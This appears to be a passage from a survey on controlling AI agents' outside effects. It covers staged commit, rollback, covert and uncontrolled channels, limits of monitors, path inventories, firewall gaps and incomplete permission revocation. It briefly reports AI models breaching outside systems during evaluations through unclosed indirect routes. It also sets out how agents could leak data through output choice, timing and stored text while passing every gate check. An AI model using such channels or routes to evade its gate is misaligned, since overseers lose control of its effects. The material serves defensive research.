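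### How Atomix decides that a task can settle

Cordon's outbox would hold both the flight reservation and the email. Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix to perform reversible effects immediately, so the booking agent gets real booking numbers and Atomix holds only the email.

Atomix was designed partly for agents that work on the same things at the same time. Suppose one agent is cancelling a hotel booking while another is changing its date. The second agent reads the booking, plans for several seconds and then writes the new date. Locking the booking only during each call doesn't help, because the first agent can cancel it while the second is planning. Locking it for the whole task would work, but other agents would have to wait through the planning too.

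Atomix divides the work into four events: execute, seal, frontier check and settle. During execution, it orders transactions with numbers that Mohammadi and colleagues call epochs, and records each resource that a transaction reads or may change. Once no calls are running, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) seals the transaction. Any later addition to the list of resources and effects causes an abort. Without the seal, a transaction could pass the check and then touch something that the check hadn't covered.

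The frontier check establishes that no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. Let R(T) be the resources on the sealed list of transaction T, and e(T) the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. Each resource r has a marker, frontier(r). The orchestrator may move the marker up to e only when every transaction that touches r and has an epoch below e has finished. T may commit only if

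frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Suppose the cancellation has epoch 5, the date change has epoch 7, and the hotel booking's marker is at 5. The date change is ready first, but it waits because the marker is below 7. The cancellation can go ahead because the marker has reached 5. Once it has finished, the orchestrator moves the marker to 7, and the date change meets the condition.

Committing the second agent's transaction would still be a mistake, because the booking it was meant to change no longer exists. Atomix therefore also keeps a version number for each resource. For example, the second agent might read version 3 of the booking before the cancellation raises the number to 4. The mismatch shows that the agent's plan relied on old information, so Atomix aborts the transaction and schedules a retry from the current state.

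If everything passes, Atomix releases the email and accepts the reservations as final. If not, it discards the email and cancels the reservations, starting with the most recent one. Operators can use the same procedure to explore alternatives. An agent could prepare a Tuesday trip and a Wednesday trip as separate transactions, and the orchestrator would commit the better one and abort the other. The airline would briefly hold seats on both days.

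The frontier check controls timing and conflicts but doesn't assess whether the task was a good idea. Atomix lets the operator add a function that examines the sealed transaction and can veto it, and the check on the whole task would go there. In tests without such a function, Atomix committed all 22 of the invalid transactions it received.

Atomix also has a milder form of the blocking problem. An agent that hangs can keep a marker from moving, and later transactions on the same resource then wait until the orchestrator gives up on the agent. Moving the marker early would avoid the wait but let transactions commit out of order.

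### Staging at the gate is not two-phase commit with the airline

Cordon and Atomix both stage effects at the gate, but neither runs two-phase commit with the outside services. In the booking example, the airline doesn't vote on whether to commit, promises nothing about the rest of the trip, and doesn't know that a transaction exists.

| | Two-phase commit | Cordon | Atomix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the airline receives before the decision | A provisional request, then a prepare request | Nothing | An ordinary reservation |
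| What the agent learns from the airline before the decision | A provisional booking number | Nothing | A final booking number |
| What happens to the flight if the task aborts | The airline drops the provisional seat | Cordon cancels the outbox entry | Atomix asks the airline to cancel |
| Whether the airline can still refuse once the decision is to commit | No, it has voted yes | Yes, the seat may have gone | No, it has already accepted |

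Cordon sends nothing to the airline until the end of the task, so an abort leaves no trace there. But it then has to release several requests to companies that haven't promised to accept them. The hotel may accept and the airline refuse, which the all-or-none rule was supposed to prevent.

Atomix detects refusals early enough to keep the email from going out. The tradeoff is that if the task aborts, it has to request cancellations on the providers' usual terms.

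Atomix also has the late-refusal problem when a task contains two effects that nobody can undo. Suppose the agent has to email both the traveller and the traveller's employer. Atomix sends one message after the other, so if the second fails, the first has already gone out. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which message was sent. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that no system placed above the tools can prevent this partial result unless the services themselves provide a commit protocol.

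### When a rollback is complete

An operator who relies on an abort needs to know which effects it will undo. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built from separate processes so that it can keep working after any one of them dies. The paper's recovery guarantee covers an effect only if the system alone can modify the place where the effect happens and can restore that place to its earlier state.

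An agent can safely undo a change only if it can restore the old version and nobody else has acted on the new one. An agent can save the old version of a shared calendar and put it back, but if a colleague has added a meeting since the agent's change, restoring the old version deletes that meeting too. If the agent overwrites a file without keeping a copy, it can't restore the old version, even if nobody else can write to the file. A delivered email meets neither condition, because the agent can't take it back and the recipient may already have acted on it.

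Cordon's shadow copy satisfies the condition while the agent is working, because nobody else writes to the copy and Cordon can throw it away. The real folder may not satisfy it, since a developer could be editing the same files, so Cordon has good reason to check that staged files and their targets are still consistent before it finishes an interrupted commit.

Jia and colleagues leave two options for effects outside the condition. The system can withhold the effect until it has safely saved the state that produced it, or it can compensate afterwards and accept a state that is equivalent only by a looser standard.

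Crash tests by Jia and colleagues show why the condition matters for recovery as well as for aborts. The researchers killed 80 agent sessions at four points in the cycle of a tool call, and all 80 resumed and finished. The replacement process repeated exactly the calls missing from the saved record, including calls that had already run but whose results the old process hadn't saved. They allow this only for calls that are safe to repeat. Repeating a payment call safely would require an idempotency key or something like it, so that the payment isn't made twice.

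### Plans that depend on a real reply

Staging deprives the agent of feedback in these systems too, as it does with GitHub's pull requests. When Atomix holds an email, it tells the agent that the message is queued, and the agent continues planning as though the message will go out. The lack of a real response can stop a task. Suppose a purchasing agent has to ask a supplier whether a part is in stock and order it if it is. If the gate holds every message until it can check the whole task, the supplier never receives the question, and the agent never gets the answer it needs to place the order.

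The shadow copy avoids this problem for files, because the agent can read and test its own uncommitted work, but it can't reproduce a supplier's response. The gate could return a plausible made-up reply so that the agent can continue, but the rest of the plan would then depend on a guess, and the actual task might unfold differently from the one checked at the end.

Holding effects back can also make the agent's statements false. The agent may tell its user that it has written to the supplier, but then the check fails and the gate deletes the message. Cordon can partly prevent this because it treats the final answer to the user as an outside effect and can hold it with the others. But if the agent needs to ask its user a question halfway through a task, it can't get an answer while the question is held.

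Supporters of staged commit can reply by making the transactions smaller. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that each transaction cover the smallest unit of the agent's intent whose effects have to settle together. They expect this to be one phase of the agent's work, more than a single call but less than a long workflow. The purchasing agent would send its question in one transaction and place the order in another, after the supplier has replied.

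*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that works this way. In each transaction, the agent explores the data with read-only code, runs an analysis and validates the result. If validation fails, the system leaves the attempt out of both the workspace and the agent's memory, and the agent tries again, so later transactions build only on results that have passed.

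One validation test measures whether the exploration results influenced the code. The system calculates the model's confidence in a passage of code twice, with and without those results in the model's input. Confidence here is the exponential of the average log probability of the passage's tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces. If the two figures are close, the model would have written much the same code without looking at the data, so the system has reason to inspect the code. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over leading agents on data-analysis benchmarks. The result is evidence that frequent validation helps an agent get its answers right, but the benchmarks don't test whether the method contains an agent that is trying to do something else. This is also a favourable case, because most of the agent's effects are local files that the system can discard.

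When a task with outside effects is split into smaller transactions, each check covers less of the task. When the purchasing agent's question to the supplier is checked, the order doesn't exist yet. The check can confirm that the supplier is on an approved list and that the message contains no secrets, but it can't detect that the agent is about to order the wrong part. If the second check catches that mistake, the gate can still block the order, but the supplier has already learned what the company is interested in buying.

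An operator can carry records from one transaction to the next to recover some of what is lost. Suppose a rule allows an agent to delete at most 100 files. An agent that deletes 90 in each of two transactions passes both checks if each check starts counting from zero. With a running total, the second check counts 180 deletions and refuses the last 90. Carrying records also works in the outage example, as long as the transaction that sends the Slack message has the record that the summary came from logs containing a key.

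The gate can't enforce a rule like "reserve all three or none" just by keeping records of earlier actions. If each reservation is its own transaction, the flight is final before the agent has asked about a hotel, and a record of the flight doesn't cancel it. With one action per transaction, the gate works like the monitor that Schneider studied, which can keep a record of the whole run and stop the next action but can't hold an earlier one until the later ones are known.

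## The case that consequences escape any gate

Suppose an operator has everything that supporters of gates and staged commit ask for: the agent has no credentials and no route around the gate, the rules are right, and every airline and hotel takes part in a proper commit. The gate still decides only whether a message leaves. Any harm comes from what people and programs do after they receive it.

The outcome of a message depends on both the message and the state of the world it reaches. A gate can restrict which messages an agent sends, but it doesn't control the state of the world and has little information about it. An email saying "the meeting is on Thursday" is harmless to most readers, but it could make one of them miss a job interview. Limiting messages therefore limits outcomes only if the operator also assumes something about the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proves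 guarantees for programs that act through a gate, states this as a condition. Even if the agent has no other way to act, the guarantees depend on what other parties and outside services do, and on the passage of time.

### The confinement problem

The oldest version of this argument is about leaks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a program that calculates a tax bill from the customer's income. Computer scientists already knew how to stop such a program from reading the customer's other files. The confinement problem is to stop it from passing the income on to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

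He sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage, where the program writes something that an unconfined program can read, either at once or later.
- Legitimate channels, which carry the outputs that the program is supposed to produce. The owner needs a copy of the bill for the service, for example, and the amount can convey something about the data.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

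An agent's operator is in the customer's position, and anybody outside who wants the operator's data takes the place of the program's owner.

Lampson's simplest safe rule, total isolation, forbids a program with no memory of earlier calls from calling any other program. He considered this impractical and worked out looser rules.

| Rule | What it requires | What it would mean for a booking agent |
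|---|---|---|
| No memory | The program keeps nothing from one call to the next | The agent forgets the traveller's preferences after every run |
| Transitivity | Any program it calls is either trusted or confined too | The operator has to trust the airline's systems, since it can't confine them |
| Masking | The caller determines everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels | The traveller chooses the flight and writes the email |
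| Enforcement | The operating system makes the program's use of covert channels match the caller's specification | Requests leave at a pace the operator has set, which may mean slowing the agent down |

Masking is the rule a useful agent can't follow. It was reasonable for Lampson's bill because the customer could calculate the amount from published prices and the owner could refuse the job, as with an ordinary purchase order. But a traveller uses a booking agent because she doesn't know which flight to take. If she had to determine every word and choice that went out, she would be doing the agent's job herself. Masking can still work for part of an output. Silverlock's design limits the nightly summary to a status and some totals, and a gate that calculated the totals itself would mask those as well.

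Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the easier option of limiting how much information the covert channels could carry. He estimated that restricting the form of the bill could similarly reduce its leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though reducing it to zero would be much harder.

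### Five kinds of uncontrolled channel

Lampson dealt only with leaks, but an agent can also change things through channels that a gate can't observe or interpret. It can do this by accident, without an attacker.

Reading is one such channel, because the web address an agent requests can contain a private key. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that websites commonly log the addresses they receive. A read request can also trigger a change. An agent tidying an inbox might open a newsletter's "unsubscribe" link to see where it leads, and so remove its user from the mailing list. A server may make such changes even in response to the ordinary read requests that web standards call "safe". MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, explains that the term means only that the requester isn't asking for a change. The software consultancy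 thoughtbot quotes an older version of the standard, which warns that a server's response to a safe request can include "potentially harmful" behaviour.

A permitted service can also take further steps on the agent's behalf. Willison (2024) describes how Slack and Discord fetch a page linked in a message to show its title and a picture. The operator's gate approves one message to Slack, but Slack's servers then contact a website that the gate never checked. *AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), a theory of how to govern long-running systems of agents, calls a service like this "boundary-coupled", meaning that the operator controls the agent's access to it but can't also set its rules, stop it and guarantee a record of what it does.

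An agent's output can also have consequences through whoever reads it. Suppose an agent writes a weekly stock report and has no access to purchasing. It reports that printer paper is running low, and the office manager orders fifty boxes. The order goes out under the manager's authority, so withholding purchasing credentials from the agent does not prevent it. If another agent reads the report instead, it might place the order without any person having considered it.

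Stored text can have the same effect days later. An agent without network access might add "book the usual hotel" to a shared to-do list, and on Monday a booking agent with a company card might act on it. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, counted six channels through which a coding agent could carry something past a context reset. None was the network, so disconnecting the agent would have closed none of them. The count covers a single agent, but *Stop Means Stop* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its own controls for agents. Those controls can block unapproved network traffic, but shared files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine need separate rules.

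The last kind of channel is the agent's choice of which permitted outputs to send and when to send them. Suppose a scheduling agent may propose any of four meeting times but never proposes one of them, Tuesday morning. A colleague might guess that the user has a regular appointment then. A choice among N options can convey at most log₂ N bits, so each proposal can convey up to two bits. Every proposal is acceptable, so checking them one at a time gives a gate no grounds to block any.

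### When a small leak does a lot of harm

Lampson's easier alternative relies on the assumption that a small leak does little damage. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that this assumption fails if the sender can choose what to leak and the receiver can work out what the message means.

Suppose a lender's agent reads 10,000 loan files of a million bits each, and the operator limits hidden leaks to 20 bits a day, or two billionths of the data. Twenty random bits would be worthless, but 20 bits can also answer 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular borrower is likely to default. So even when the limit on information holds, it doesn't limit the harm.

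For this to work, the sender and receiver must both know which question each bit answers. Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents may not need to discuss it, because their shared knowledge makes some questions stand out. In the same way, two people who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. An attacker who planted the agent's instructions would have an easier time, since the instructions could specify the question.

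A limit on leakage does limit harm in some cases. Schroeder de Witt requires at least one of these conditions:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The two sides have no shared way to settle on a harmful question.
- The channel carries less information than the entropy of the most harmful fact available.

Entropy measures how many bits it takes on average to convey a fact. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p, it is

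H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This comes to 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 bits when p is 0.1. A limit of 20 bits a day therefore protects well against someone who wants to copy the loan files, but poorly against someone who wants to know about one borrower. An operator who has measured a hidden channel's capacity still needs to know how much damage the worst single fact could do if leaked.

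The paper's argument is theoretical and depends on the claim that nobody can remove every hidden channel from a capable agent. If that claim is right, reducing capacity further won't help much when one bit is enough.

### Histories that look the same to the gate

A gate can also release a harmful action because it lacks the information to recognise it, as with the confirmation email that reads the same whether or not the flight was booked. Chen and colleagues state this limit for any mechanism M that decides whether to release an action. With π_M(H) again standing for the part of the history that M can observe, two histories are indistinguishable to M when

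H ≡_M H′ ⟺ π_M(H) = π_M(H′).

If the action is permitted in H and forbidden in H′, M errs by releasing it in H′ or refusing it in H. Deciding at random doesn't help, because if M releases the action with probability q, it errs with probability q in H′ and 1 − q in H, and these add up to 1.

Chen and colleagues direct this argument at existing defences, especially gates that check one tool call at a time. They built 45 test workflows in which the agent would cause a harmful effect over several steps. Controls modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of these effects in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, but it is evidence that a gate does better when it observes more of the history.

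The argument applies to Cordon too, because the formula holds for any M. Whether an action is allowed depends partly on what the user currently wants, and Cordon can observe only what the user has expressed. If the traveller decides not to go on the trip but hasn't told anybody, Cordon's records don't change, so it would still release the confirmation email. Chen and colleagues accept that their guarantees cover only operations that pass through Cordon and have effects it can observe.

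Defenders can respond by letting the gate observe more. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a gate also track the steps it won't block, because it needs that context for later decisions.

Romanchuk and Bondar give a reason to doubt that a gate could ever observe enough. An observer who records at most R bits per step can distinguish at most 2^(Rt) histories after t steps. If the number of possible hidden states grows faster than that, for example as 2^((R+δ)t) with δ > 0, some states must produce identical records. With R = 1 and δ = 0.5, there are 32,768 possible states after ten steps but only 1,024 possible records.

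The conclusion depends on the hidden states growing that fast. Two states with the same record may also both be harmless, and then it doesn't matter if the gate confuses them. The result rules out a gate that can reconstruct everything inside a growing system, but a gate might still judge most actions correctly.

### Second-order effects

An action can also be dangerous because of what it makes possible later. Romanchuk and Bondar describe an agent that installs a connector for making payments and attaches a credential for deploying software, but doesn't use either yet. A log of outside changes would be empty. They call this a second-order effect, meaning a step that expands what the system can do later, even if it changes nothing outside right away.

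Some second-order effects are structural, such as new tools, permissions, running agents or connections between agents. Others leave all of these alone and loosen the rules. To define loosening, Romanchuk and Bondar use the system's reach, which is the set of all sequences of outside actions that it could carry out within n steps under its current rules. If s is the state before a change in the rules and s′ is the state afterwards, the change counts as an expansion when

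Reach_n(s) ⊊ Reach_n(s′).

The new reach must include all of the old one and more. Suppose an agent has tools for email and payments, but the rules permit only email. Within two steps it can send nothing, one email or two emails, so its reach contains 3 sequences. If the operator also permits payments, the reach grows to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 sequences, although nothing has left the system.

*AI Space Physics* proposes more gating, requiring a decision and a record before any second-order change takes effect, as for an outside action. Its test for structural changes is deliberately broad, with a formula that covers any difference in the tools, even the removal of one. Reviewers could therefore fall behind. If 12 changes arrive each day and reviewers can handle 10, 40 will be waiting after 20 days. The operator then has to slow the agent down, hire reviewers or let some changes through unchecked.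 Silverlock's rule that permissions can only narrow avoids much of this work, but it excludes tasks that turn out to need a new tool.

An agent's influence can also grow without any change in its tools or rules. If a booking agent does well for a year, its user may stop reading the itineraries before approving them. A mistake she would have caught in the first month could then go through.

### The defenders' reply

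Defenders of gates can accept most of these objections because they claim only to limit an agent's authority and the volume of its actions, not every consequence. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), for example, argues that every action should pass through a governed boundary, but excludes the social and institutional dimensions of AI governance from its scope. In the refund example, the caps limit the shop's direct loss, whatever the customers do with the money.

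Employers don't get a stronger guarantee from human staff. A shop can limit the refunds a clerk may issue and keep the clerk out of the payroll records, but it can't control what customers do after talking to the clerk. It also can't be sure the clerk won't give away a secret by hesitating before an answer.

The comparison fairly describes what rules can do, but employers rely on more than rules. Staff can lose their jobs or face prosecution, and they often question a strange instruction. They also work slowly enough for a manager to intervene. A thousand copies of an agent may make the same mistake within minutes, so limits on volume matter more for agents than for clerks.

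Takashita gives a calculation that supports fixed limits. Suppose each agent asks to start b others, and reviewers approve a share p of the requests. Each agent then starts bp others on average. If p is above 1/b, the number of agents tends to grow. With b = 4 and an approval rate of 30%, each agent starts an average of 1.2 others, so the population can keep growing even though reviewers refuse 70% of requests. A fixed limit on the total number of agents stops the growth at any approval rate.

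Limits on authority and volume work better against some uncontrolled channels than others. They can limit much of the disclosure that happens through read requests if the gate treats each request as an outgoing message. OpenAI describes a safeguard that detects when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, then asks the user to confirm the request or blocks it. The gate still can't determine what a website will do when it receives a request for a permitted address.

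Operators can also restrict some services that take further actions on the agent's behalf. For instance, apps that post to Slack can turn off link previews for their messages. But other services may take actions that the operator doesn't know about or can't turn off.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes a better solution for stored text, which is to record where each stored item came from and check later actions against the origins of everything that influenced them. The system refuses an action if any of those origins is untrusted, unless somebody has specifically permitted it. An item with no recorded origin counts as untrusted. If the to-do list's entry came from an untrusted source, the booking agent couldn't act on it without such permission. The system must intercept every read and write of stored items, so it depends on complete mediation just as the original gate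 does.

The reply is weaker when a reader acts on what the agent wrote. The agent that wrote the stock report can't order paper itself, but its gate doesn't limit how much the office manager orders. The manager's own spending limit does that, and if the reader is another agent, that agent's gate can limit the order too. The possible damage therefore depends on what everyone who might act on the report is authorized to do, and the agent's operator may not know that.

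Limits on authority and volume are least effective against leaks through the choice and timing of actions, since an agent can reveal information this way while staying within both limits. To prevent these leaks, defenders need to control how private data influences the output. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) describes a programming language for agents with a machine-checked proof of a property called noninterference. For private data, this means that changing the data doesn't change the probabilities of the outputs an outsider can observe. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from whether the program finishes.

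Many useful tasks also need an exception to noninterference. A scheduling agent has to let its user's private calendar influence the times it proposes, or it will propose times when the user is busy. Somebody then has to decide how much the proposals may reveal about the calendar. Garby and Gordon note that such exceptions are hard to audit in the leading systems.

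## Can every path to an effect be listed?

Supporters of gates and of staged commit both assume that no effect can occur without passing the gate. To check this, an operator must know which paths to an effect exist. Identifying these paths is sometimes called effect-boundary enumeration, though papers use several other terms.

### The procedure

An operator can go about it like this:

1. List everything through which the agent could act: credentials, network endpoints, running processes, sockets (the connection points that programs use to exchange data), tools and shared storage.
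2. Beside each item, write down every effect it can produce, including effects the agent doesn't need.
3. Find out what each allowed service can itself reach, and follow those connections until they end or leave the operator's control.
4. Set up the environment to refuse anything that isn't on the list.
5. Run a test program in the agent's place, with the agent's permissions, and try to cause effects that the gate doesn't record.
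6. Repeat all this after any change to the credentials, tools, software or network.

For the booking agent, the list might begin as follows.

| Path | Effect the operator wants | Other effects it can produce | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and hotel keys | Reservations | Cancellations, changes to the traveller's profile | The gate holds the keys and permits only reservations |
| Mail tool | A confirmation to the traveller | Mail to anyone else | The gate fixes the recipient |
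| Calendar key | The trip in the traveller's calendar | An emailed invitation to every guest on the event | The gate refuses events with guests |
| Web access | Fares and opening hours | Disclosure through the addresses requested | A proxy permits only approved sites and checks each request |
| Shared folder | A saved itinerary | Instructions that another agent may follow | The system records where each file came from |
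| Command line | Scripts that compare prices | Whatever the machine's keys and connections allow | A virtual machine holds no keys and has one exit |

An operator would probably grant the calendar key so that the agent can make entries in one person's diary. But calendar services commonly email everyone on an event's guest list, so the agent can also use the key to send mail. The rule on the mail tool doesn't block these emails, because the calendar company's servers send them. The operator has listed the path but missed one of its effects, much as an Atomix user might put an effect in the wrong class.

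It is hard to list every path through careful review alone. Suppose a deployment has 40 paths and a reviewer has a 98% chance of finding each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

Refusing unlisted paths makes many of these omissions harmless. If the operator forgets to list the hotel's website, the gate refuses the connection, the booking fails and somebody notices. But if the operator forgets that the calendar sends mail, nothing fails, because the calendar is on the list and the gate lets the mail through. The gate also can't refuse a path that doesn't pass through it.

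### AID-Guard's inventory

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) makes its guarantee formally conditional on this kind of inventory. It describes a protocol for tying a user's approval to the effect that eventually happens. In the paper's example, a user approves one reimbursement email, then a compromised program changes the recipient before the email goes out. AID-Guard compares the request with the approved one again at the last moment.

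The comparison is useless if the program can send email some other way. The operator therefore has to declare a protected effect domain, which consists of the credentials, endpoints, processes, sockets and other paths that can produce the approved effects. Each path must go through AID-Guard's adapter or through a tool that enforces the same rules.

A maintainer owns the inventory and advances a version number, called the boundary epoch, whenever a credential, endpoint, process or outgoing route changes. AID-Guard checks this number at several stages and rejects a request if the number changes before the system has recorded that request for submission. A later change can't recall a request that has already gone out.

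The prototype's inventory has 39 items. Tong and colleagues checked each with a mechanical test and found that it either went through the adapter or didn't exist in their setup.

| Kind of path | Items | Passed | Absent | Examples of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 11 | 6 | 5 | Scan files and process settings for keys |
| Service endpoints | 6 | 6 | 0 | Try aliases, redirects, proxies and direct connections |
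| MCP connections | 6 | 2 | 4 | Inspect the official software's interfaces |
| Processes and network routes | 5 | 2 | 3 | Observe running programs, sockets and outgoing traffic |
| MCP functions | 2 | 1 | 1 | Inspect the tools on offer |
| Background and administrator routes | 6 | 0 | 6 | Search the service's code and database structure |
| Other names for the same resource | 3 | 3 | 0 | Look up the resource under each name |

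The score of 39 out of 39 is less impressive than it may seem, because the whole system ran on one computer with made-up credentials and 19 of the items were absent. A company's real mail system would have administrator consoles and scheduled jobs, so the six background and administrator routes would probably need more work than the rest of the table.

The prototype also doesn't search for routes that the maintainer left out. The guarantee fails if even one omitted route can produce a protected effect, or if the agent is given access to the real credential. Tong and colleagues demonstrated this with a separate program that held its own copy of the credential and made the same change as the protected system without passing through AID-Guard. The guarantee also fails if an attacker takes over the gateway, the database of approvals or the adapter.

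Within those limits the gate did well. The researchers ran 13 tests that each altered one detail, such as the boundary epoch, and none caused an unauthorised effect. They also submitted 44 attacks from AgentDojo directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent. All 44 caused harm without protection, but AID-Guard blocked them all and let through 44 matching legitimate requests. However, the simulated attacker could act only by submitting proposals to the gate, so the test measured how well the gate screens requests, not whether the inventory was complete.

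Agents completed far fewer tasks under strict approval. Those built on DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 48 ordinary tasks without AID-Guard and 20 with it, and those built on Qwen3 Max completed 42 without it and 25 with it. Of the failures, 38 were on tasks that the same model had completed without protection. In 33 of those 38, the agent used a permitted function with details that didn't exactly match the approved ones, and in only one, it chose an unlisted operation. So in this benchmark, most of the loss came from approving each action word for word, and very little came from refusing unlisted operations. An agent with an open-ended job would need unlisted operations more often than one with a fixed set of tools.

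### What makers say their gates don't cover

Companies that sell coding agents publish some of the gaps in their controls. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, a separate product from Agentic Workflows, works behind a firewall by default. GitHub says the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or programs that start during the operator's setup steps, and it has no effect outside the GitHub Actions environment. GitHub also says sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

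GitHub configures some MCP servers by default, even in a new installation. An operator who lists only the tools they added themselves will miss these servers.

The default allowlist is also broad. It includes the package repositories for common operating systems, several container registries and the package registries for a dozen programming languages, because the agent needs them to install software. An entry for a domain covers all its subdomains. By default, each code repository's administrators can add entries, which combine with the organisation's. A security team that reviews only the organisation's list may therefore miss entries that are in force.

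A firewall around the operator's environment can't filter tool connections that start elsewhere. OpenAI's developer documentation says that some tools connect from the operator's environment and others from OpenAI's service. It also warns that code written by the agent can read the key that connects the environment to OpenAI. The key permits only that connection, which is a sensible precaution because the operator can't hide the key.

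In *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, Schrock (2026) proposes that operators write such gaps down. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and is not a standard. Its July 2026 version would require an operator to state which paths the gate covers and which bypass it, including direct connections, emergency access, administrator access and alternative protocols. The operator couldn't claim complete mediation unless the protected system rejected every significant alternative path or put an equivalent gate on it.

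An auditor can check a written list of paths and show that it's incomplete by finding one that isn't on it, although the list itself doesn't close any path.

### Following what allowed services can reach

The third step of the procedure is harder than it looks because each connection may be reasonable by itself. Suppose a test machine can contact only an internal file store, which can contact a backup service, which can contact the internet. Nobody has given the test machine internet access, but a path exists if something on the machine can make the file store and the backup service pass its requests along.

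Let A be the systems the agent may contact directly, and N(X) the systems that members of X can contact. The operator needs to examine

R = A ∪ N(A) ∪ N(N(A)) ∪ …

In the example, A contains one system and R contains the file store, the backup service and everything on the internet. If all the systems belong to the operator, R stops growing after a few steps and somebody can list everything in it. Once R includes an outside company's service, the operator can't compute what the next step would add.

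In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models breached outside systems during evaluations through paths their operators hadn't closed, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that blocking direct internet access wasn't enough, because shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links could provide indirect routes.

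OpenAI's remedies closely match the later steps of the procedure. It is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may have no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of pages for particular jobs. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach, so that those services don't become a way around the gate.

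OpenAI designed the new setup assuming that an attacker might compromise any single workload, service or machine through an unknown flaw. Two separate layers now limit network access, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own limits. The layers matter because a software flaw is a path that nobody granted, so an inventory of credentials and permissions won't include it. OpenAI says that even if a whole cluster is compromised, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward".

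OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether the controls work, and is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses. This is the company's own account of its repairs, and it describes several of them as work in progress. Of these repairs, probing from inside is the most likely to find paths that the people who wrote the list forgot.

### Resources the agent acquires while running

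Some lists go out of date for routine reasons. OpenAI publishes the network addresses its cloud agents connect from, and tells companies that rely on the list to fetch it regularly because the addresses can change. The problem is harder when the agent's own permitted actions add new paths.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that obtain cloud machines, credentials, accounts or other agents during a task. Suppose an operator lets an agent spend 20 dollars on one cloud machine with read-only access. The agent orders the right product at the right price, and the provider delivers it, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and can contact outside networks. The order, payment and receipt could be identical for a harmless machine, so a gate that checks only those records can't distinguish the two machines. Chen and colleagues'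 argument about identical histories therefore applies to purchases too.

Zhu and Wang's gate quarantines whatever the provider returns, so the agent can't use it. A program called a resolver then queries the provider for what the resource can do. If the answer leaves out a detail that matters, the resolver must assume the worst case consistent with the evidence. If it can't establish a worst case, the resource stays in quarantine.

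In simplified form, the gate activates a resource x only if

cap(x) ⊑ F and Safe(H ∪ {x}).

Here cap(x) is what x can do, F is the most that this kind of acquisition may produce, ⊑ means "no wider than", and H is the set of resources already active. The second condition is needed because two resources that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An operator might let an agent hold either a key to private data or a key for publishing, but not both. Each key would satisfy the first condition, but the second condition would block whichever key the agent tried to acquire later.

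H covers everything under the same controlling party, so an agent that may have one helper can't get four by signing up under four names, even if the helpers are free. A refund doesn't remove a resource from H, because the agent may still have a working credential after it gets its money back.

In tests on five kinds of resource, the reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected the gate to Docker, a program that runs containers, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorisation. They had specified the cases and the correct answers beforehand, so the results support the logic of the rules but don't measure how often real providers return more authority than a customer ordered.

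The method works only for kinds of resource that somebody has registered, along with a reliable way to work out what each can do. Zhu and Wang have good reason to restrict it this way, because in the general model of access rights, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program could eventually obtain a particular right. An operator can't list all the authority that an unrestricted agent might acquire, but can restrict the agent to acquisitions whose results the gate can check.

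### Withdrawn permissions that still work

Removing a permission can fail too. Large systems often have several gateways, each with its own copy of the agent's permissions, so a removal has to reach every copy. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a removal reaches only some of the copies.

The researchers set up 16 cloud computers, eight of which were gateways. When they ended a session, an identity server sent a signed notice to two receivers, each of which was meant to pass it to four gateways. In the fault condition, the researchers blocked the link between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored and acknowledged the notice, so the withdrawal appeared to have worked from the identity server's side.

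The researchers then sent 225 calls that relied on the withdrawn permission, 112 of them through the cut-off gateways. They counted successful calls by checking the file store and the database for the file or row each one created, instead of trusting the gateways' replies. All 112 calls through the cut-off gateways took effect. The result was the same in each of 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. No calls took effect when the notice reached every gateway, or after the researchers restored the link.

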